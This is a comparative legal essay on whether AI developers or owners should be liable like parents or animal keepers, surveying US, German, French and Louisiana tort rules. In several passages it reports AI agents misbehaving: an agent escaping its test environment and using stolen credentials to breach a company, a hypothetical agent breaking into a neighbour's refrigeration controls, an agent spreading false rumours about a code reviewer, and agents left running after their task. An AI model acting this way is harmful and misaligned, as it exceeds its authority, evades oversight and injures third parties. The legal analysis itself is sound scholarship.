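# Treating AI developers like parents: the parental liability analogy for autonomous AI

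## What tort law asks of parents and of animal keepers

Supporters of the parental liability analogy compare the people who make, own or run an artificial intelligence system that learns to the parents of a child, and use the comparison to propose who should pay when the system does damage. The question arises because such a system can cause harm that nobody chose and has no money to compensate the victim.

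Courts already decide who is liable when children and animals cause harm. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, expected American judges to reason about AI by analogy because Congress seemed unlikely to legislate, and listed both children and animals as possible analogies. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that the rules for harm done by children and domesticated animals already supply the structure that AI cases need. The parental analogy is still mostly a sketch spread over a few works, while other writers have developed the animal analogy further.

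Both versions borrow from tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. But the rule for parents varies by jurisdiction. On the same facts, a parent in Illinois may owe nothing, a parent in Germany may owe full compensation unless they prove they supervised the child properly, and a parent in France may owe full compensation even with that proof. A proposal to treat developers like parents therefore means little until it specifies which jurisdiction's rule would apply.

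### Four kinds of liability

Suppose a twelve-year-old, a dog and a wolf, in three separate accidents, run into a lane and knock a cyclist off her bicycle. Each time, she breaks her wrist and the bicycle is a write-off. The child has a mother, and each animal has a keeper, the person who owns or has charge of it and is responsible for the harm it does.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The cyclist has to show what the mother or the keeper did wrong, for instance that the keeper left a gate open. If the cyclist cannot show this, she bears the loss.

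Under presumed fault, liability still depends on whether the adult took care, but the adult has to prove that they did, or that proper care would not have prevented the accident. This burden of proof decides cases in which evidence is missing. If nobody can establish how the dog got out, the cyclist loses under negligence but wins under presumed fault.

Strict liability applies however careful the keeper was. A wolf's keeper must pay for the harm the wolf causes even if the fence was high, the lock was sound and any sensible person would have thought the enclosure safe.

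Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to the wrongdoer. The standard case is an employer who pays for an employee's carelessness. Because it requires a wrongdoer, in the example it can only apply to the child's conduct, since the law can treat a twelve-year-old as careless but not a dog or a wolf.

Children can also be liable themselves. Under section 828 of the German Civil Code, children under seven are not liable for damage they cause, but older children are, unless they lacked the insight to recognise their responsibility. Where parent and child are both liable, section 840 makes the child alone bear the final loss, so a parent who has paid can in principle recover the money from the child. Animal keepers and owners of software systems have no such claim against the animal or the software.

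### Parents in the United States

At common law, the judge-made law of most American states, parents are not liable for a child's wrongs merely because they are the parents. The Illinois Appellate Court stated this rule in *Lott v. Strang* (2000), along with the usual alternative, a claim for negligent supervision, which is the parent's own failure to take reasonable care in controlling the child. The standard wording comes from section 316 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of American tort law. Under that section, a parent must use reasonable care to control a minor child if the parent knows or has reason to know that he or she is able to control the child, and knows or should know of "the necessity and opportunity" for doing so. In *Dortman v. Lester* (1968), a Michigan court quoted the section and described the result as a parent's liability "for his own wrong" rather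 than for the child's.

Illinois judges read those conditions narrowly. In the Restatement's illustration, a father learns that his six-year-old is firing a .22 rifle at a target in the street and does nothing, so he is liable when the child hits a passer-by. In *Lott*, a teenager who was allegedly drunk drove across the centre line and hit another car head-on. His parents knew that he had struck a sheriff's car a year earlier, and the injured family argued that the parents should have taken away his keys. The court dismissed the claim, reasoning that one earlier accident did not put the parents on notice that this one was likely, and that section 316 covers moments when a parent can step in but imposes no general duty to regulate a child's behaviour over months and years.

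The judges contrasted this with an earlier Illinois case, in which a three-year-old pressed the silent alarm button at his mother's desk in a bank. Six days later a colleague warned her about it, the boy pressed it again, and a police officer was hurt while responding. That claim could proceed because the mother knew her son had done the same thing in the same place and was close enough to stop him.

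The dissenting judge in *Lott* wrote that Illinois lacks judgments against parents of careless drivers because the family's car insurance normally covers the child, so victims seldom need to sue the parent. If he is right, the lack of such judgments is weak evidence that judges think parents should not pay.

Not all states follow section 316. In *Crisafulli v. Bass* (2001), a litigant before the Montana Supreme Court counted three state supreme courts, including Montana's, that had declined to follow it in two decades.

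For what happens once a parent knows about a child's misconduct, Hilbert relies on a cyberbullying case, *Boston v. Athearn*, which the Georgia Court of Appeals decided in 2014. In May 2011 a thirteen-year-old boy and a friend set up a fake Facebook profile in a classmate's name, with a doctored photograph of her, and filled it with racist and sexual posts and false claims that she took illegal drugs. Within a day or two the profile had more than 70 connections. The school informed the boy's parents on 10 May, and they barred him from seeing friends after school for a week. They never looked at the page or told him to delete it, and it stayed up for eleven months, until Facebook removed it shortly after the girl's family sued.

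The parents argued that they could not have foreseen any of this before the school told them. In tort law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind, and the parents may well have been right about the page's first days. The court held that their duty to supervise did not end with the first publication. Each further reader added to the harm, and from 10 May the parents knew enough to act. The court did not decide whether they were liable, but sent that claim back because a jury could find that their carelessness after that date had caused part of the girl's injury. Hilbert applies the same duty to companies that learn of harm from a system already in use.

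Legislatures have also made parents liable, usually within limits, even when they supervised properly. Section 1714.1 of the California Civil Code makes the parent or guardian with custody and control vicariously liable for a minor's wilful misconduct, jointly with the child. The statute caps this liability at $25,000 for each tort, and the state's Judicial Council adjusts the cap for inflation every two years. *Liability Limits of a Parent or Guardian Having Custody and Control* (2025), in the California Rules of Court, puts it at $56,400 from 1 July 2025. For personal injury, the parent owes only medical, dental and hospital costs. If the twelve-year-old ran into the lane without looking, the cyclist recovers nothing under the statute. If he pushed her over on purpose, she can recover the hospital bill and the price of the bicycle up to the limit, but not lost wages or damages for pain.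 To recover more from the mother, she has to prove negligent supervision, which is not subject to the cap, as Plaintiff Magazine's *Bad parenting does not always equal tort liability* explains.

Louisiana, whose private law descends from French and other civil codes, goes much further. Article 2318 of its Civil Code makes father and mother responsible for the damage done by a minor child who lives with them, or whom they have placed in someone else's care. In *Turner v. Bucher* (1975), the Supreme Court of Louisiana applied the article to the father of a six-year-old who had ridden his bicycle into a 62-year-old woman on a New Orleans pavement. Everyone accepted that a child of six could not be negligent, and the courts found no negligence in the father either. He was still liable, whether or not he could have prevented the collision. A parent can avoid liability only by showing that the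 harm was caused by the fault of the victim or a third party, or by a chance event. For the parent to be liable, the child's act must be one that would be wrongful if a person of normal understanding did it.

The Louisiana judges had just made animal owners strictly liable too, and they quoted with approval an 1885 decision that compared a small child's power of discernment with an animal's. Three judges dissented, including the chief justice, who objected that the majority had created "a new no-fault liability". The Louisiana Second Circuit Court of Appeal (2022) still describes article 2318 as strict liability.

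### Parents in Germany and France

German law falls between the law of Illinois and that of Louisiana. Under section 832 of the German Civil Code, a person whom the law obliges to supervise a minor must compensate for damage that the minor unlawfully causes. The law presumes that the parent supervised poorly and that this caused the damage. The parent escapes liability by proving either that he or she supervised properly or that the damage would have happened anyway. The same rule applies to anyone who takes over the supervision by contract. A University of Würzburg teaching sheet lists section 832 under presumed fault, together with section 831, which covers people who use others to carry out tasks. An employer can thus escape liability under section 831 by proving careful selection and supervision, a defence that vicarious liability in the strict sense would not allow.

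French parents had a similar defence until 1997, when the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, replaced presumed fault with strict liability in *Bertrand* (Scattolin, 2025, *Loi n° 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025*). Parents can no longer avoid liability by proving that they brought up the child well or supervised the child carefully. Parliament wrote this change into the Civil Code with *Loi no 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025* (2025). Article 1242 now makes parents who exercise parental authority automatically liable ("de plein droit"), each for the whole sum, unless a court or a public authority has entrusted the child to someone else. The statute also dropped the old condition that the child live with the parents.

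French law retains little of the idea that parents pay because they were in control. Scattolin mentions parents who still fell under the rule although their child had lived with a grandmother for twelve years by private arrangement. In *Epoux X. v. Mutuelle générale de l'Education nationale* (2000), the Cour de cassation rejected the argument that parents could not have prevented an accident because their son was at a medical and teaching centre at the time. Only force majeure (an overwhelming outside event) or the victim's own fault would free them. The child need not have done anything wrong. Since the early 2000s the court has asked only whether the child's act directly caused the damage, although Scattolin reports that some commentators wanted the 2025 statute to settle the point expressly. The French rule therefore goes further than Louisiana's, which still requires an act that would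 have been wrongful in an adult, and it is not vicarious liability in the ordinary sense.

French families can bear this rule largely because ordinary household insurance covers the damage a child causes, however serious the child's fault. The 2025 statute lets the insurer recover up to €7,500 from a parent convicted of seriously neglecting parental duties, if the neglect is connected with the damage. Scattolin doubts that insurers will do so often, because convictions are hard to obtain and insurers can choose not to claim. In practice, then, insurers pay most of the compensation under the strictest of these parental rules.

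### Keepers of animals

Under the traditional common law, an animal keeper's liability depends first on the kind of animal. Scherer gives the example of a pet wolf that escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens. The owner is strictly liable, even if the wolf had always been tame. If the animal were a chihuahua, the neighbour would generally have to show that the owner knew of its dangerous propensity, meaning that particular animal's tendency to cause a particular kind of harm. The cyclist can therefore recover from the wolf's keeper without evidence of the wolf's past behaviour, but she needs evidence that the dog had run at people before to recover from its keeper.

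The rule for animal keepers resembles negligent supervision by parents, and some courts describe the two in nearly the same words. The Arkansas Supreme Court, for example, looks for a parent's knowledge of the child's "tendency or proclivity" to commit harmful acts. But a parent who knows of the tendency is not liable if they take reasonable care, whereas a keeper who knows a dog is dangerous and keeps it anyway is liable for the resulting harm even if they were careful.

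Under German law, an animal keeper's liability depends on what the animal is used for. Section 833 makes keepers strictly liable for injury to people and damage to things, with an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, economic activity or subsistence. The keeper of a working sheepdog can therefore avoid liability by proving that they took reasonable care or that such care would not have prevented the harm. This exception does not cover pets, so the owner of a pet chihuahua with no history of aggression is strictly liable in Germany, but would have a good chance of avoiding liability in an American court.

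*Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (Mayrhofer, 2023) compares liability for human, animal and technical agents. Mayrhofer gives three reasons for treating the danger from a pet as special: nobody can fully control an animal, the danger is great or at least considerable, and it is in a sense "unnecessary". Mayrhofer does not regard human agents as uncontrollable in the way animals are, which may help explain why a German parent has a defence that a German pet owner lacks.

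An animal's keeper is whoever possesses it in his or her own interest, whether or not that person owns it, and is liable only for injuries that arise from a danger specific to animals (Bezzenberger 2007, *§ 833 BGB*). The Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany* warns conservationists that they remain liable for animals they release until those animals are truly free-living.

| Rule | Kind of liability | What the victim must prove | How the defendant can escape |
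|---|---|---|---|
| US common law, parents (Restatement § 316) | Negligence | Ability to control the child, notice of the need and opportunity to act, lack of care, resulting harm | By showing reasonable care, or if any element is missing |
| California § 1714.1, parents | Vicarious, capped | Wilful misconduct by the child; the parent's custody and control | No escape through care; the cap limits the sum |
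| Louisiana art. 2318, parents | Strict | Damage from an act that would be wrongful in a person of normal understanding | Fault of the victim or a third party; chance event |
| Germany § 832, parents | Presumed fault | Damage that the child unlawfully caused | Proof of proper supervision, or that it would not have helped |
| France art. 1242, parents | Strict | Damage that the child's act directly caused | Force majeure; fault of the victim; official placement of the child with a third party |
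| US common law, wild animal | Strict | Harm by the animal | No escape through care or the animal's tame record |
| US common law, domestic animal | Strict once the keeper knows of the danger | Harm, and the keeper's knowledge of the dangerous propensity | Lack of that knowledge |
| Germany § 833, pet | Strict | Harm from a danger specific to animals | No escape through care |
| Germany § 833, working animal | Presumed fault | Harm from a danger specific to animals | Proof of reasonable care, or that it would not have helped |

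## The AI developer as parent

No single author sets out the whole argument for treating a developer as a parent, but it can be put together as follows. Some AI systems learn and then act in ways that nobody told them to. People still shaped what such a system tends to do, and they can watch and correct it while it is running. The system has no money, so it cannot compensate anyone it harms. A child is in much the same position, and the law already makes parents liable for what a child does, so it should make the developer liable for what the system does.

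Hilbert describes a case that fits the first two steps. The operators of an AI agent had disabled its safety classifiers, the filters meant to stop dangerous behaviour, to measure its raw capability. To get a better score on the test, the agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of an unrelated company. Roughly 17,600 of its actions were recovered, covering four and a half days. Nobody had told the agent to attack that company, but people had chosen its goal and switched off the safeguards.

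The argument's weakest step is its claim about existing law, which holds in France and Louisiana but not under the common-law rule that Illinois courts apply. Under that rule, parents are liable only for their own negligence, so a developer held to it might face less liability than a household appliance manufacturer, whom American courts can hold strictly liable for a defective product. The argument's proponents also disagree about who counts as the parent.

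### Who the parent would be

Scherer's 2016 essay treats the owner of an AI system as its parent. It lists five models for AI (corporations, animals, employees, children and prisoners) and offers the child as the choice "if we really want to anthropomorphize". A new system would have very limited rights and gain more as it "matures", provided it behaves. Its owner would be civilly, and perhaps criminally, liable for harm the system causes while in the owner's care.

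Scherer describes the parental model in three sentences and does not defend it. As worded, it makes owners liable whether or not they were careless, which is closer to French law than to American law. Section 316 of the Restatement, the usual American rule for parents, looks more like Scherer's employee model. Under that model, owners must choose a system carefully for its role and supervise it, particularly if they know it poses a risk.

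Hilbert spreads the parent's role across everyone involved in the system and compares each stage of building and running it to a part of raising a child. The first stage is choosing an objective function, the measure of success used to train the system.

| Stage | Who acts | Counterpart in child-rearing | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Investor, developer | Parents' basic choices of language, values and culture | The system's basic capabilities, dispositions and known failure modes |
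| Training and alignment | Developer | Upbringing, schooling, rewards and discipline | The same |
| Deployment | Provider, deployer | Rules of a school or club | Choice of use and audience, safeguards, warnings, promises |
| Use | End user | Directions from a teacher, coach or friend | Instructions, ignored warnings, deliberate misuse |
| Care after deployment | User, operator | Stepping in when signs of failure show | Failure to watch and correct |

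In this scheme, only the investor and the developer are clearly like parents. The others are closer to schools, teachers and friends, and Hilbert writes that "it takes a village to raise an AI". A court would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and what it should have foreseen, then divide the damages. If the court could not separate the parties' contributions, the victim could collect all the damages from any one of those parties. This differs greatly from the French rule, which makes the parents liable for the whole sum.

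Hilbert takes the idea of a machine that needs an upbringing from Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that nobody could expect to find a good "child-machine" on the first try. One would have to teach such a machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing was proposing a way to build an intelligent machine, and the passage doesn't cover who should pay for its mistakes. Hilbert adds the legal argument that teaching is a deliberate act and that people are responsible for how they do it.

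The legal part rests largely on one example. A parent lends a car to a fifteen-year-old for driving lessons and cannot fully control the driving, even from the passenger seat. Hilbert says the parent is still liable, and lists the possible grounds:

- vicarious liability as owner of the car, which corresponds to choosing the objective function;
- negligence in teaching the child, which corresponds to training;
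- negligent entrustment (handing something dangerous to a person one should know is unfit to use it), which corresponds to deployment;
- negligent supervision, which corresponds to care after deployment.

The example shows that one defendant can be liable on several grounds at once, and the same is true of developers. But it is weaker support for the parental analogy than it seems, because vicarious liability as the car's owner and negligent entrustment are not parental rules, and could apply just as well to an uncle who lent the car. "Still liable" also overstates the common-law rule, since the claim against the teenage driver's parents in *Lott* failed. A parent in the passenger seat is easier to sue because they can reach the wheel, but under section 316 the injured person must still prove that the parent was careless.

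In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, Shrestha (2021) leaves the court to decide whether the manufacturer or the user is liable for harm caused by autonomous AI. Shrestha distinguishes automated AI, which follows instructions written in advance, from autonomous AI, which learns from its surroundings and acts on its own judgment. A smart thermostat that starts the cooling above 75 degrees Fahrenheit is automated. If it does damage, the cause is human design or misuse, and ordinary product liability and negligence rules are enough. Harm from autonomous AI comes from human influence rather than design, so Shrestha proposes a two-part test for it. The court first asks whether the system's independent judgment caused the harm, rather than the manufacturer's design or a modification by the user. If it did, the court weighs whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the decision, and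 may hold either, both, or neither liable.

Shrestha raises the parental comparison only as a question, asking whether users would have to take responsibility for a learning machine as they would for a pet or a child. Most of today's AI agents do their learning before release, and users add instructions and stored notes rather than further training. The developer has therefore usually had more influence on the agent's dispositions, while the user has had more on the particular task. Shrestha's distinction does not settle which of these should count for more.

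### The German rule by analogy

German courts can extend a statute by analogy if the law has an unintended gap and the interests at stake are comparable to those the statute covers. For AI developers, the obvious candidate is section 832 of the Civil Code, which makes parents liable for harm their children cause unless they prove they supervised them properly.

German authors have shown little interest in the parental analogy. Mayrhofer bases the treatment of human agents on section 831, the employer's rule, instead. Konertz and Schönhof (2020), in *Das technische Phänomen „Künstliche Intelligenz“ im allgemeinen Zivilrecht*, also examine AI as a possible helper in performing a contract or carrying out a task. They warn that some legal writers overestimate what AI can do, which is a reason to be cautious about comparing it to a child's mind. Other German monographs discuss applying section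 832, the parental rule, by analogy, but only for a page or two, and they turn to other options for reform, such as a new strict liability statute.

Section 832 applies to someone who already has a duty to supervise, whether by law or by contract. Family law imposes that duty on parents, but no comparable law imposes it on developers. A judge who used the analogy would therefore have to invent the duty before presuming that the developer had breached it. The rule for employers avoids part of this difficulty because it applies when someone chooses to use another person for a task. Its result is much the same, since an employer, like a parent, can escape liability by proving that they took proper care.

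Presumed fault has nevertheless entered the American debate. Hilbert points out that a victim can hardly prove which design choice in a huge model caused a given output, and recommends that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. Hilbert draws this rule from American product law, but it resembles the German parental rule more than any other parental rule.

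### A $60,000 loss under each rule

Suppose a flower wholesaler uses an AI agent to cut its electricity bill. The agent lowers the charges by breaking into a neighbouring cold store's control system and switching off the refrigeration. The neighbour, a stranger to both the wholesaler and the developer, loses $60,000 worth of vaccines. The table shows what the developer would owe if a court treated it exactly like a parent. The neighbour bears the rest of the loss unless somebody else is liable.

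| Rule | Developer proves it took proper care | Nobody can prove whether it took care | Developer knew of a similar break-in and did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US common law (§ 316) | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| California § 1714.1 | $56,400 if the misconduct counts as wilful, otherwise $0 | The same | $60,000, through negligent supervision |
| Louisiana art. 2318 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Germany § 832 | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
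| France art. 1242 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The rules give the same result for a developer that knew and did nothing, but not for developers that were careful or whose care nobody can prove either way. Victims rarely have access to a developer's records, so the middle column may well matter most in practice. In that column, the results under the American common-law rule and the German rule differ by the full $60,000.

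California's statute is the hardest to apply because a court would have to decide whether software can commit wilful misconduct. The agent did bypass a lock in pursuit of a goal, but a judge might hold that only a person can act wilfully, in which case the neighbour would recover nothing under the statute. If the judge did find wilful misconduct, the cap would leave her $3,600 short unless she could also prove negligent supervision. Louisiana's rule is easier to apply because it only requires an act that would be wrongful in a person of normal understanding, and breaking into a neighbour's controls meets that test.

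California's statute applies to the parent with custody and control. Once the agent is working in the wholesaler's business, that description may fit the wholesaler better than the developer, and the wholesaler would then owe the $56,400. The Louisiana and French rules keep parents liable while a child is privately in someone else's care, so they fit a developer that licenses its model to others.

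Hilbert's approach would divide the damages instead. If a court put 50 per cent of the responsibility on the developer, 30 per cent on the wholesaler as deployer and 20 per cent on a software firm that had removed a safeguard, they would owe $30,000, $18,000 and $12,000 respectively. These percentages are invented, and Hilbert offers no formula for calculating each party's share.

These sums all assume physical damage to goods. If the agent had instead cancelled the neighbour's orders and cost her $60,000 in profit, she might recover nothing in an American negligence case, because defendants usually owe strangers no duty to protect them from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, urges courts to extend the duty to economic injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. Without that change, the common-law version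 of the parental analogy would leave out much of the harm that AI agents can do, since many of them work with money and data rather than physical things.

### Companies are not families

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, rejects the child analogy. A child's supervisor is usually clear, but an AI system's could be its owner, operator, designer, trainer or programmer, and the analogy gives no way to choose among them. Lior also points out that AI systems, unlike children, are built to carry out people's orders. Lior prefers agency law, the rules on people who act on another's behalf, and describes the "AI child" as a "judgment-proof agent of its custodian", meaning an agent with nothing for a creditor to seize. But as Shrestha notes, agency law normally requires the agent to be a person.

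Lior's point about purpose can be taken further. Treating parents leniently makes some sense because raising children is not a business. Parents also do not choose a child's temperament, and they cannot keep a child away from other people until it passes a set of tests. A developer, by contrast, sells access to its model, designs it and decides when to release it. A court that applied the lenient American rule to developers would therefore be giving companies leniency meant for families.

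A supporter of the analogy can answer by borrowing France's strict rule. French parents pay in full for harm their children cause, however well they supervised, even though they neither profit from their children nor designed them. A developer profits from its product and designs it, so the case for making it pay looks stronger. But French families can bear the rule because most have household insurance, and a developer could face much larger claims. If one in every million users of a product with 900 million users caused a $60,000 loss in a year, the developer would owe $54 million. A very large company could pay that or insure against it. Shrestha reports a worry among scholars that strict liability would keep new firms out of the market, and also the reply that AI should reduce accidents overall, so the burden may be small. Settling this requires accident rates, and Hilbert notes that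 no system yet tracks harm from AI.

Another answer is that developers do not really choose a model's traits. They choose the data and the objective, and training then produces behaviour they did not pick and may not want. Hilbert compares this to making a die, where the maker fixes the odds but not the roll. This brings the developer somewhat closer to a parent, but the difference remains, because a developer that dislikes what it finds in testing can retrain the model or keep it off the market.

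### Maturity without money

Parental liability is temporary. A German child can be liable from the age of seven, and an adult is liable for their own wrongs and can earn the money to pay for them. Scherer models an AI system's rights on a child's, which grow over time, but does not explain what happens to the owner's liability when that growth ends. Lior doubts that the comparison holds at all, because sanctions on parents are partly meant to help a child become a responsible member of society, and AI systems do not develop in that way.

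Ending a developer's liability at certification also creates a financial problem that neither of them spells out. Suppose a regulator had certified the wholesaler's agent as mature a week before the break-in, ending the developer's liability. The neighbour would have a $60,000 claim against software that has no money to pay it, or no claim at all. The developer would also have an incentive to seek the certificate early.

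Hilbert avoids the problem by never treating the system as an adult. On the related question of whether AI output is protected speech, Hilbert quotes the view that "at some point, the speech is no longer the programmer's", but responds that liability remains while the system carries traces of its makers' intentions. Liability would end only if a system replaced its own goals with ones untraceable to any human input, and Hilbert says no such system exists. This position protects victims but weakens the analogy, because parents' responsibility normally ends when their children grow up.

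The alternative is to let the system own property. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) argues that American company statutes already allow this. A founder sets up a limited liability company, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software determines, transfers the hardware and intellectual property to the company, and then withdraws, leaving it without members. The company can own property, make contracts and be sued. *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018) disputes this. According to Bayern, Scherer's objection is that courts would not let a company continue once its only member had left. Bayern replies that two such companies could own each other, so that each had a member.

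Even if Bayern is right about the statutes, the agent's company might have almost no money. If it held $5,000, the neighbour would still be $55,000 out of pocket. Scherer's 2016 essay explains that a corporation's shareholders can become liable if they knowingly put in too little money to cover its debts. A similar rule could partly solve the problem by keeping a developer liable until it had funded the system properly. Mayrhofer favours having businesses that act through human helpers stand surety for them, which means guaranteeing the helpers' debts. This would carry over to AI systems only if they could owe debts themselves.

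Ohio's House Bill 469, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood". Under such a law, no AI system could come of age and take over its own debts, so the developer's liability could end only if another person or company, such as the deployer or a compulsory insurer, paid instead.

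## The AI developer or owner as animal keeper

Many writers who want somebody to pay for the harm a learning machine does compare the machine to an animal rather than a child. An animal acts on its own and can be unpredictable, but it belongs to somebody and is never liable itself. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* explains that a victim can sue legal subjects, such as people and companies, but not legal objects, and that pets and robots are both objects. The comparison also avoids a difficulty in the parental analogy, which is that children grow up and become responsible for their own debts. As *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022) mentions, it also avoids the dispute over how autonomous a machine really is, because a judge can hold a horse's owner liable without deciding whether horses have free will.

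The legal scholar John Danaher describes an owner who loses hold of a horse while leading it through a village, where it wrecks the farmers' market (*Are robots like animals?*, Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). Even the best trainer cannot control a horse at every moment, but that does not free the owner from liability.

### Careless owners and dangerous breeds

Danaher names Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu as the foremost proponents of the animal analogy. In *Robots as Animals* (2009), they proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for "the negligent supervision of that machine", as the owner of a domesticated animal is. This is milder than the analogy suggests, because it leaves out the strict liability of a keeper who knows that a dog is dangerous. The neighbour with the ruined vaccines would recover from the flower wholesaler only if she could show what the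 wholesaler did wrong, such as ignoring an alert, which is nearly the American rule for parents.

The word "owner" also suits a robot better than a current AI model. The wholesaler probably owns only a subscription to a model that runs on the developer's computers. German law offers a more useful test. Mayrhofer defines the keeper as the person who has the power to decide about the animal, pays for it in his or her own interest and bears the economic risk of losing it. The developer of a hosted model meets all these conditions for the model. The wholesaler meets them, at best, for the one agent it set to work on its electricity bill, so a court would first have to decide whether the "animal" is the model or the agent. If the wholesaler had downloaded the model and run it on its own machines, it would be the keeper and the developer more like a breeder.

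*Liability in Robotics* (Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues, 2010) divides robots into dangerous and safe ones and, drawing on dangerous-dog laws, suggests that bans or restrictions might be appropriate for the dangerous ones. This division is easier to make for machines with a fixed job. An industrial arm is heavy and strong whoever owns it, while the same language model can write greeting cards in one office and run a refrigeration plant in another. An AI equivalent of a dangerous-breed list would have to account for the systems each model can access as well as the model itself.

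### Weinstock's four canines

In the Harvard Gazette's July 2026 interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, rates AI agents on two scales. Domesticity is an agent's relationship to a responsible party, or how far anyone can control it. Dangerousness is how much harm it can do, and access to money raises it considerably. The classification grew out of a reading group on self-driving cars, and Weinstock has since expanded it with the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Josh Joseph.

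| Type | Domesticity | Dangerousness | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | High | Low | An Air Canada chatbot offered a discount that the airline did not want to honour, and the customer sued |
| Pitbull | High | High | Military AI, which has a clear owner whose task is to train it to behave |
| Fox | Low | Low | After a member of an open-source project rejected an agent's code, the agent spread false rumours about that person |
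| Wolf | Low | High | An agent empties somebody's crypto wallet and has no clear owner |

On this view, the same model is like a Pomeranian when it works at a help desk and like a pitbull when someone gives it the company's bank login. Much of the danger then depends on the deployer, which seems right. Domesticity is a less clear scale because it combines having an owner with being under control. The horse in the farmers' market was out of control but had an owner, which was what mattered to the stallholders.

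Weinstock's wolf also differs from the one in common-law textbooks. Judges hold the keeper of a wolf strictly liable, but Weinstock means a wolf in the forest, which has no keeper. If it bites someone, "there's no one to sue". Strict liability therefore doesn't solve the problem of ownerless agents, because it still requires a defendant.

An agent can lack an owner even though somebody must have started it. Weinstock accepts that a person who makes an agent is normally responsible for any agents it creates in turn. But he expects chains of thousands of agents in which nobody can trace the harm to a person. Other agents may be forgotten, which Zittrain calls "set it and forget it". Weinstock compares an agent still running after its task has ended to a stray dog. If the wholesaler went bankrupt and its agent kept running on a prepaid server, the neighbour could collect little from the wholesaler,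 but the company that trained the underlying model might still be in business. Weinstock's classification has no separate place for that company. This is a serious gap, because the company, as the stray agent's breeder, may be the only solvent defendant left.

Most of his proposals are meant to tie agents to people. A bank's website could turn away any agent that lacked the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, and an online shop could let agents browse but not buy. He wants comprehensive rules graded by domesticity and danger, and cites the medieval English Charter of the Forest, which dealt with dogs, wolves and foxes. For agents that nobody controls, he suggests considering a kind of incorporation, so that they could sue and be sued.

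The collar looks the most practical of these ideas, because it gives a victim a name to start from before anyone has worked out who was at fault. But it would not have helped the neighbour, because an agent that breaks in bypasses the point where a website would check its collar. Incorporation would give her a defendant, but possibly one with no money to pay damages.

### Section 833 by analogy

The German debate is about section 833 of the Civil Code, which sets a strict rule for pets and a milder one for working animals. Oliver Brand favoured liability based on the working-animal rule in his 2019 writing on robots in medicine and nursing. Mayrhofer rejects any extension of section 833 by the courts.

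The pet rule is hard to extend because, on the prevailing German view, strict liability exists only where the legislature has provided for it. Mayrhofer would not apply the rule even to laboratory bacteria and viruses, although they spread and change in ways nobody can fully control. Austria's Supreme Court is more willing to extend strict liability by analogy, notably to dangerous businesses.

Extending only the working-animal rule would have a perverse result. Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines and a collector keeps one for amusement. The hospital would have to prove that it took care, while the collector would be liable only if the victim proved carelessness. For animals, the stricter rule instead applies to the person who keeps one for pleasure.

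Mayrhofer also considers the German parental rule, and concedes that a system still learning during use resembles a minor. But the presumption against parents and employers is based on their being able to tell what the person in their charge is likely to do. A lay user often cannot tell what a machine is likely to do by watching it, and machines make different mistakes from people.

Mayrhofer advises against strict liability for all autonomous systems, though a legislature could still create it. Nobody can fully control such systems, but the danger they pose, unlike a pet's, is not generally "unnecessary", because they often replace a more dangerous human or are useful in some other way. Toy robots are the closest to pets, but they typically cannot bite, kick or pass on a disease, and their owners can switch them off. Where autonomous systems are very dangerous, as in road traffic, Mayrhofer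 attributes the danger more to the setting than to their autonomy.

This last point, made in 2023, is much less convincing now. It works for a machine that stays where its owner put it, but the agent in Hilbert's case left its test environment. When software can move through networks, its autonomy helps determine its setting, so a harmless first assignment is poor evidence that it is safe. This objection doesn't apply to the toy robot, so it supports stricter treatment for only some agents.

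After a book-length comparison with animals, Mayrhofer proposes a reform of product liability law that puts the main burden on the manufacturer, who has the most influence on the risk and profits from it. Manufacturers would remain liable for defective products. They would also be liable without a defect if a product posed a special danger, which the courts would identify case by case. Each kind of claim would have its own cap. A business using the system would guarantee the victim's claim against the manufacturer, but could usually avoid liability by proving that it had not carelessly made that claim harder to enforce.

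### Made by people, or trained like a dog

In *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018), which Philosophical Disquisitions quotes at length, Johnson and Verdicchio agree that manufacturers and owners should not escape liability, but they reject the comparison with animals as the reason. They argue that people create robots entirely, whereas an animal's owner only trains something that nature supplied. People understand a robot's circuits and write its software, and even a machine that learns depends on human designers and trainers. Johnson and Verdicchio would apply negligence and strict liability to robots "simply because they are manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability".

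The choice between animal rules and product rules affects who pays. The neighbour would claim against whoever keeps the agent, perhaps a flower wholesaler, under animal rules, and against the company that made it under product rules.

Danaher replies that the distinction between natural and artificial is unclear for both animals and robots. People have selectively bred domestic animals for generations, and robot makers start from inherited materials and techniques. Nobody has complete knowledge of a robot that teams assemble from existing parts and opaque software. Extensive knowledge does not create responsibility anyway, since scientists have mapped the neural circuitry of the worm *C. elegans* and nobody holds them responsible for what worms do. Danaher also thinks the analogy is useful for answering the claim that a machine's autonomy should excuse its maker.

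On control, Danaher recalls the neuroscientist José Delgado, who put electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped its charge by radio. The law could require owners to fit their animals with such devices, and Danaher suspects the main reason it doesn't is that people would find this cruel. How much control we demand of a keeper therefore depends partly on the animal's moral status. If robots had moral status too, Johnson and Verdicchio's contrast would be weaker.

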